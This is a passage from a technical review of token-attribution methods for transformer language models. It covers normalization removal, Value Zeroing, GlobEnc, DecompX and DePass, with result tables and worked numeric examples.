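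This result concerns whole heads and the final normalization, so it isn't an error rate for token contributions within a block. Baroni and colleagues also measured the score of a single word. Part of that score may be common to all words and have no effect on the probabilities, so the error could be smaller for the difference between two words' scores.

They then removed the cause of the error. In each normalization, they replaced the standard deviation of the current vector with a fixed average:

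(x − μ) / σ_average ⊙ γ + β

Fixing the scale of every normalization at once ruined the model, so the researchers changed one normalization at a time and continued training after each step. An extra penalty kept the standard deviations similar across positions. The loss on web text was higher than in GPT-2 models given the same additional training, by 0.067 for the smallest model and 0.025 for the largest. With a fixed scale, the attribution and the direct effect are mathematically identical, and the measured difference was zero.

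These models are not exact substitutes for the originals. They were too confident in their predictions, and on one dataset a few sequences raised the largest model's average loss to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's vector normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but without normalization it stayed between 300 and 500. Attention sinks weakened much less. The share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell from 55 to 45 percent.

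Removing normalization did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with one from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer. The softmax that sets the attention weights is an obvious candidate, but they didn't test it separately.

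Later work reached similar losses by other methods. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, started training with ordinary normalization and gradually replaced it with a fixed scaling in all layers at once. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent if they kept the final normalization. They found that the final normalization has a separate role, because without it a model can lower its loss just by making all its scores larger. But keeping it leaves in place the source of the error that Baroni and colleagues measured. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model that uses an alternative to softmax raised the loss by only 0.0087. None of these experiments shows that the method works on a current large language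 model.

Some replacements for normalization would not make attribution any simpler. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes Dynamic Tanh, which passes each coordinate through an S-shaped function:

γ tanh(αx) + β

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports better results with a similar function. Neither function computes a scale from the whole vector, but the output for a sum is still not the sum of the outputs for its parts. With α = 1, an input made of two parts of 1 each gives tanh(2) = 0.96, while applying tanh to each part and adding the results gives 1.52. To divide the output among tokens, a researcher would have to hold a separate slope fixed for every coordinate, whereas layer normalization needs only one fixed scale per position.

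### Value Zeroing

A different approach is to take a token's contribution away and see what changes. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed a method of this kind called Value Zeroing. To measure what token j contributes to position i in one layer, they set token j's value vector to zero in every head. They left the queries, keys and residual connection as they were, ran the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward part, and compared the new output with the original:

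Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(original output at i, output at i without j's value)

Value Zeroing leaves the token in the layer's input because deleting it would also change the attention weights. The other tokens would then receive more attention, and the measured effect would combine the loss of one token with the added weight on the others. Value Zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, as norm-based attribution does, but recomputes the normalization scale.

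Value Zeroing can only compare what different tokens add through attention. Zeroing a token's own value vector removes only what the token adds through attention, and the residual connection still carries its full input vector. The method therefore doesn't measure how much of the output comes from the token's own input, and it has no equivalent of the context-mixing ratio.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on sentences in which a single word determines the right grammatical form. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They used 4,276 such examples, half for additional training and half for testing. BERT chose the right form 96 percent of the time before the additional training and 99 percent after, so it had to be using the decisive word. A good measure should give that word a high contribution to the vector at the blank.

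Attention weights assigned the decisive word less importance than random scores would, while attention norms did much better. Norms for the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalization, seemed to show that BERT couldn't use the word at all. Value Zeroing, which covers the whole layer, showed that BERT did use it. Value Zeroing also did best in two other models of the same type, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

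The way the measures were scored partly explains why the block-level norms failed. Mohebbi and colleagues scaled each measure so that the contributions to the blank added up to 1. The residual connection adds a long vector to the blank's own term and leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged, so the decisive word's share falls. Their other score depended on rank, and it can't exceed one half for a single decisive token if the blank itself ranks first. The low scores therefore show that the word's vector is short compared with what the residual connection carries, not that BERT ignores the word. Similarly, a 9 percent share in the readout example doesn't show that the context is irrelevant.

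The comparison also can't show that including the feed-forward layer caused the difference in results, because Value Zeroing differs from block-level norms in two other ways. It removes vectors instead of measuring them, and it leaves the residual connection out of the token's own score.

Two further tests compared the measures with independent evidence. For the first, Mohebbi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the right form was singular or plural from the vector at the blank. They then checked whether the decisive word scored higher on a measure in the layers where the classifiers did better. For the second, they blanked out one input token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right form fell. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before the additional training.

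| Measure | With classifier performance, by layer | With the effect of blanking out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attention norms | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms with the residual | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation in both tests, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. BERT has only 12 layers to compare, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.26 is also low, and additional training raised it only to 0.31. Attention norms came second in both tests, which supports using length to compare context tokens with each other. Adding the residual changed only the blank's own term, but it lowered the norms' correlation with classifier performance from 0.52 to −0.35.

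Mohebbi and colleagues also objected to the context-mixing ratio, arguing that the residual connection dominates it and carries a vector that already contains context from earlier layers. Neither point refutes the finding that a single block mostly preserves its input. Value Zeroing can't test that finding because it never removes the residual vector.

### Objections to removal

Removing a token can understate its contribution when another token supplies the same information. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing". Deleting either "great" or "amusing" may leave a model's prediction unchanged because the other word is enough, so both words appear unimportant. They made this objection to the blanking-out test that Mohebbi and colleagues used as a standard, but it also applies to Value Zeroing, which removes one token at a time too.

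Modarressi and colleagues also tested Value Zeroing in their masking experiments on RoBERTa, using rollout to combine the layers, and it performed poorly. They acknowledged that different settings may have contributed. Mohebbi and colleagues had tested models on filling in a blank, while Modarressi and colleagues used models trained to classify sentiment and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rollout may also partly explain the poor result.

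Removal can still be informative when several words carry the same information. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) applied Value Zeroing to short biographies with two to six words that each reveal the person's gender. The earliest of these words contributed most to the vector used to predict a later pronoun in BERT, while the latest contributed most in GPT-2. Attention norms gave consistent results, but attention weights and rollout showed no clear pattern.

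Amirzadeh and colleagues also measured the effect on the prediction, because a change in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses the difference. They replaced a word's value vector with its value vector from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, and recorded how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. As before, the earlier words mattered more in BERT and the later ones in GPT-2.

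Setting a token's value vector to zero is not a neutral change for a model that never encounters a zero vector in training. It also removes the token's portion of any constant that all the value vectors share, such as the value bias, and so counts that portion as the token's contribution. Replacing the vector with one from a similar text keeps the constant and changes only what differs between the texts, but the researcher first has to write a suitable alternative text.

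Unnatural inputs can also bias the evaluation. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests favor methods that also alter the input, because both respond to the same disturbance. This bias could have helped Value Zeroing in the blanking-out test, although the method removes value vectors inside the model rather than words from the text.

Cancellation causes a different error. If we apply Value Zeroing's distance to the attention outputs in the cancellation example, removing (5, 0) reverses the output's direction and gives the largest possible distance, 2. Removing (−5, 0) only lengthens the output, so the distance is 0. The distances differ this much even though the two vectors are equally long and sum to zero. In the readout example, removing the context gives a distance of only 0.005. Value Zeroing can detect such a short vector if the feed-forward network in the same layer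 amplifies it, but not if a later layer does.

Removing tokens in groups would reveal both redundancy and cancellation. Hassid and colleagues removed all of the context at once by letting each position attend only to itself. This shows how much a model depends on its context, but not which tokens it depends on. Testing every possible group would show both, but even a 20-token text has more than a million groups. Value Zeroing takes much less computation, with one extra run of each layer per token, though a 122-token text still requires 1,464 layer runs in BERT-base. Norm-based attribution gets all its vectors from a single run of the model.

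## What changes when the rest of the layer is included

BERT's context-mixing ratio describes a vector halfway through a layer. That vector then passes through the feed-forward network, another residual connection and another normalization before it reaches the next layer. Extending the analysis to the end of the layer can change which input tokens seem to matter, and sometimes reverses their ranking.

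### Adding BERT's second normalization

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the norm-based analysis to the end of the layer, except for the feed-forward network itself. If x̃ᵢ is the output of the attention block, the output of the whole layer is

oᵢ = LayerNorm(x̃ᵢ + FFN(x̃ᵢ))

The residual connection and the normalization split into one term per token, as they do in the attention block, but the feed-forward network doesn't because it is nonlinear. GlobEnc therefore omits the network's output and passes each token's vector Fᵢ(xⱼ) directly to the second normalization. The network still affects the standard deviation that this normalization divides by, but this scales all contributions to a position by the same factor.

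The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The classifier in these models uses only the final vector of [CLS], so the researchers used rollout to estimate how much each input token contributes to that vector. For comparison, they computed a gradient score for each token by multiplying its embedding, entry by entry, by the gradient of the correct class's score and taking the norm of the result. The table gives the average rank correlations between the rollout estimates and the gradient scores.

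| Measure, combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights with an assumed half share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights with a measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Attention norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with an assumed half share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms with the residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms with the residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
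| Norms with the residual and both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Replacing the assumed half share with the actual residual vector raised the correlation for norms from 0.48 to 0.73 on SST-2. The correlation for attention weights also rose, from −0.24 to 0.19, when a measured share replaced the assumed one. This measurement used each position's context-mixing ratio from GlobEnc, and the weights only divided the context's share among the other tokens. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the norms.

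The drop to −0.21 is stranger, because adding the first normalization brings the analysis closer to what the model computes. The agreement with gradients returns only when the second normalization is added too.

### Opposed weights in the two normalizations

The drop also appears within single layers, so it does not come only from rollout compounding small errors over 12 layers. Modarressi and colleagues compared the maps of single layers with gradients between each layer's input and output vectors. The map that ended at the first normalization again agreed much less with the gradients than the other two did. They ran this check on only 256 sentences because the gradients took about two hours to compute, compared with five seconds for all the other maps together.

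Modarressi and colleagues then looked at the scaling vector γ of each of the layer's two normalizations. In a few coordinates, the weight is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the mean. The outlier weights of the two normalizations were strongly negatively correlated, so where one shrinks a coordinate, the other tends to enlarge it. The researchers speculated that the two effects partly cancel.

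An invented example shows how an analysis that stops between the two normalizations could mislead. Suppose the token's own part is (4, 0) and the context part is (0, 1), ignoring the centering and the division by the standard deviation. The context-mixing ratio is 1/5, or 20 percent. If the first normalization has γ = (0.25, 1), the parts become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the ratio rises to 50 percent. If the second has γ = (4, 1), the parts return to their original lengths and the ratio to 20 percent. The 50 percent figure is correct for the vector between the normalizations, but the next layer receives the vector that comes out of the second one.

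The finding that a token's own input dominates BERT's attention blocks holds with or without this normalization, which lowers the average ratio in BERT-base by only 3.5 points. Such a small change suggests that the normalization mostly affects how attribution is divided among the context tokens, and has less effect on their total share.

The correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, not with a known truth, so a method that agreed perfectly with gradients would only be as good as gradients. GlobEnc was slightly worse than the same gradient score on all four tasks in the masking tests that Modarressi and colleagues published a year later. Arras and colleagues tested other attribution methods against a more independent standard: sentences annotated with the words that determine whether a verb is singular or plural.

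### How a feed-forward layer changes the balance

Although a feed-forward layer can't bring in information from other positions, the vector it receives already contains information from several tokens. The layer can strengthen some of it and weaken the rest.

Suppose the vector at "bank" is (4, 1), with (4, 0) from "bank" itself and (0, 1) from "river". The context's share is 20 percent. A neuron in the feed-forward layer responds only to the second coordinate and outputs six times its value in that coordinate, so the layer's output is (0, 6), all of it from "river". After the residual connection, the context part is (0, 7) and the own part is still (4, 0), so the context's share rises to 64 percent.

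This case is easy because only one token affects the neuron. Usually several tokens do, and the activation function then makes it hard to divide the neuron's output among them. BERT uses an activation function called GELU:

GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is smaller than x. GELU returns nearly x for large positive x and nearly zero for large negative x.

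Suppose the token's own part adds 3 to a neuron's input and the context adds −2. The neuron receives 1 and outputs GELU(1) = 0.84. If we apply GELU to the parts separately, we get GELU(3) = 3.00 and GELU(−2) = −0.05, which add up to 2.95. The context seems to have almost no effect, although it reduced the output from 3.00 to 0.84.

### Two remedies with the same result

Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to divide the neuron's output among its inputs. This method averages the slope of the function as all the inputs rise together from zero to their actual values. In the example, the neuron's total input rises from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU rises from 0.50 to 1.08. The average slope is 0.84, so the token's own part gets 3 × 0.84 = 2.52 and the context gets −2 × 0.84 = −1.68. The two parts add up to the neuron's actual output of 0.84.

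Modarressi and colleagues used a simpler rule in DecompX, the successor to GlobEnc. They multiplied every part by the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's point on the activation curve. Here the slope is GELU(1) / 1 = 0.84, so the parts are again 2.52 and −1.68.

The two rules always give the same result for such a function. With g for the activation function, xⱼ for token j's part and S for the sum of the parts, integrated gradients give

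xⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt = xⱼ (g(S) − g(0)) / S = xⱼ g(S) / S

because g(0) = 0. The last expression is the slope rule. Kobayashi and colleagues describe DecompX's rule as a coarse approximation and their own as exact, but the split of the activation function is identical. For GELU, both amount to holding Φ(S) constant, much as the split of the attention block holds the attention weights constant.

The methods differ in how they treat learned constants. Kobayashi and colleagues assign a separate share of the neuron's output to the constants that enter it. DecompX distributes each constant vector b among the tokens in proportion to |b · zₖ|, where zₖ is token k's vector at that point. A token therefore gets more of b when its vector is long and closely aligned with b, in the same or the opposite direction.

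Many other rules would produce parts that add up to the right total. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding each part over every possible order. In the example, it gives 1.94 to the own part and −1.10 to the context. The two rules can differ more when a neuron is switched off. If the function is max(0, x), the own part is 3 and the context part is −4, the output is zero. The slope rule gives both parts zero, so it doesn't show that the context suppressed an output of 3. The Shapley value gives 1.5 to the own part and −1.5 to the context.

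Kobayashi and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Shapley values in the smallest BERT, on ten texts of up to 15 tokens, and found similar overall results. For a 15-token text, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute, while integrated gradients took less than a second. The test was too small to show that the choice of method rarely matters, but the similar results and the difference in speed explain why they used integrated gradients.

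### Feed-forward effects in BERT, GPT-2 and OPT

Kobayashi and colleagues used this method to compare attention maps before and after each component. They analyzed 11 BERT and RoBERTa models, the smallest GPT-2 and Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT model. For each text, they computed the rank correlation between the cells of the two maps and subtracted it from 1. A score of zero means the component left the ranking of the cells unchanged.

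The feed-forward network changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalization changed them more, by 0.27 and 0.38. The feed-forward effect was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2 and OPT. These scores show how much the ranking changed, not whether the token's own share rose or fell.

To see which connections the feed-forward network strengthened, the researchers subtracted the map before it from the map after it. Many of the pairs with the largest increases formed a word or a fixed expression. In the first layer of BERT, they included "soap" and "opera", "art" and "deco", and "outer" and "space". Early layers of GPT-2 strengthened connections between pieces of a word, such as "stud" and "ies", and its third layer strengthened the one between "rather" and "than". In BERT's last layers, many of the pairs were two occurrences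 of the same word.

Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern. The correlation between a pair's increase and how strongly its words are associated in Wikipedia was only 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the layer. The classification of pairs is less certain, because one of the researchers sorted each layer's top 50 pairs by hand. Some pairs from GPT-2's last layers, such as "answered" and "therefore", have no obvious relation.

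Most of these changes don't last until the end of the layer. When Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the next normalization to the analysis, the maps became much more similar to those from before the feed-forward network. One reason is that in most layers the residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the network's output.

However, length alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the residual vector has an own part of length 8 and a context part of length 2, and the feed-forward network adds a vector of length 5 in the direction of the context part. The added vector is only half the combined length of the two parts, but it raises the context's share from 20 to 47 percent. The observed cancellation therefore also depends on the direction of the vector the network adds.

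The normalization also contributes through γ, which tends to be small in exactly the few coordinates where the feed-forward output is very large. In the layers where the network changed the maps most, the correlation between γ and the size of the output was −0.45 to −0.78 in the BERT models and −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2, but weak in RoBERTa, between 0.01 and −0.28. Leaving out the 1 percent of coordinates with the smallest γ reduced the average feed-forward effect from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

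Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the cancellation as a sign of redundant processing, but it could also be due partly to where they measured. A few very large coordinates can dominate a Euclidean norm, so a map computed before the normalization may exaggerate changes that later components hardly receive. GlobEnc's results are a reason for the same caution about maps that end between BERT's two normalizations. Even a small change in the norms can matter if a later layer depends on it, so the cancellation doesn't show that the feed-forward network's effect on context is useless.

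### Carrying the vectors to the class scores

Instead of combining norms by rollout, as GlobEnc does, DecompX keeps the vectors. It starts with each token's embedding and records, at every position i, a separate vector xᵢ₍ₖ₎ for what came from input token k. An attention layer turns these into

zᵢ₍ₖ₎ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ₍ₖ₎ W_Vʰ W_Oʰ

plus a share of the biases. The method then adds xᵢ₍ₖ₎ for the residual connection, splits the normalization as before and applies the slope rule in the feed-forward network. The resulting vectors enter the next layer.

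This keeps the information about direction that rollout discards, because a head that copies only some coordinates of a vector also copies only those coordinates of each token's part.

At the end, DecompX passes the parts of the final [CLS] vector through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative number for every class, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that class, so DecompX does not need to take a norm.

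The table shows the results of Modarressi and colleagues' masking tests on BERT-base. Each result is the fall in the probability of the predicted class, averaged over different proportions of masked tokens. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
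| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX did best on every task. It also found small sets of tokens that were enough for a correct answer. Keeping only its top 10 percent of tokens in the SST-2 sentences lowered accuracy by 2.64 points from 92.89 percent. The drop was 7.34 points with the next-best vector method and 15.6 with the best gradient method.

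The last row of the table is the most informative for norm-based attribution. With the classifier included, DecompX ranks tokens by how much their parts of the final [CLS] vector add to the predicted class's score, rather than by the norms of those parts. On SST-2, this change alone raises the result from 0.288 to 0.627. A part with a large norm can add to the other class's score, or point in a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output.

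Part of this advantage comes from the test, which measures the probability of the predicted class and so favors methods that calculate scores for that class. But the gradient methods in the table also use the class score, and full DecompX still beats them easily.

Keeping vectors instead of multiplying norms helps less. Even without the classifier, DecompX did better than GlobEnc with feed-forward networks on three tasks, but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326). Adding the feed-forward networks improved DecompX considerably on three tasks and made almost no difference on QNLI. Leaving out the biases had little effect on the rankings and slightly raised the result on three tasks, but without them the tokens' numbers no longer add up to the class score.

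Modarressi and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa on English classification tasks and lacked the resources to test models such as GPT-2. *FrugalPrompt (2025)* has since used both GlobEnc and DecompX to decide which tokens to keep when shortening prompts for current language models.

### Exact splits of current language models

The decomposition that Liang and colleagues derived for Llama and Qwen ends at the attention block. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed how to continue it to the model's final vector. For a given prompt, Golden held the attention weights, the divisors in the normalizations and the nonlinear parts of the activation functions at their observed values. The final vector is then a sum with one matrix for each input token:

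y = Σⱼ Jⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is token j's embedding, and the matrix Jⱼ depends on the whole prompt. Golden studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. These models mostly have no biases, so the sum has no constant term. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum differed from the actual vector by about one part in a million.

The norm of each Jⱼxⱼ would be a norm-based attribution for the whole model, although Golden used the matrices mainly to find which concepts they represent. The equation holds only for the exact prompt, because changing a word changes all the matrices.

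The feed-forward split is also more ambiguous in many current models, because their feed-forward layers multiply two quantities, one of which, the gate, controls how much of the other passes through. Suppose "bank" supplies a gate of 2 and "river" supplies a content value of 3, so the output is 6. Golden's method holds the gate constant and assigns all 6 to "river". Integrated gradients scales both quantities up from zero together, which assigns 3 to each if we treat the gate as a plain number. The context's share of this output is 100 percent under the first rule and 50 percent under the second. The two rules would agree in BERT's simpler feed-forward layers.

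*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries token vectors through Llama and Qwen models much as DecompX does in BERT, but uses a different rule for the feed-forward layer. It divides each neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over their parts of the neuron's input. In the GELU example, the parts 3 and −2 get shares of 99.3 and 0.7 percent, so the context's contribution to the output of 0.84 is slightly positive, even though the context lowered the neuron's input.

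Hong and colleagues call the rule heuristic and defend it with a test on Llama-2-7b-chat. They took short factual prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and removed the 10 percent of tokens that the method ranked highest. The probability of the right answer changed by 80.8 percent with the softmax rule and by 59.4 percent with a linear split much like DecompX's. With half of the tokens removed, the difference was smaller, at 98.2 percent with the softmax rule and 92.4 percent with the linear split.

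The rule may work less well for long texts, because a token that adds nothing to a neuron's input still has a weight of e⁰ = 1 in the softmax. If one token adds 3 and 99 others add nothing, the rule assigns only 17 percent of the output to the first token and divides the rest among the tokens that had no effect on the neuron. The slope rule would assign all of the output to the first token.

The result also depends on how a researcher groups the tokens. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the three pieces of the name "Darrieux" scored 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, which add up to 6.05. When they treated the name as a single unit, it scored 4.12. Comparing a token with its context raises the same problem, because the context's total may change if the researcher treats it as one unit. Grouping would make no difference with a linear rule and a consistent treatment of the biases.

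In tests on several Llama and Qwen models, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest generally lowered the answer's probability more than removing those chosen by gradients or attention weights. In Llama-2-7b-chat, switching off the attention heads and neurons with the highest DePass scores reduced accuracy more than switching off those with the longest output vectors, which again favors scores tied to the prediction over norms.

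They then added false statements to prompts and used DePass to find the words that misled the model. On questions from the CounterFact dataset, the statements lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 72.2 to 9.5 percent. Masking the words that DePass identified raised it to 55.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for an earlier method. On the TruthfulQA dataset, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models.

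DePass also gives an example of how small a token's own share of a prediction can be. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the tokens' contributions to the score of "Paris" add up to 17.12. "Capital" contributes 8.94 and "France" contributes 5.06. The model makes the prediction at the position of the final word, "is", which contributes 1.20, or 7 percent. For the continuation "known", the share of "is" rises to 11 percent, and that of "France" falls from 30 to 14 percent.
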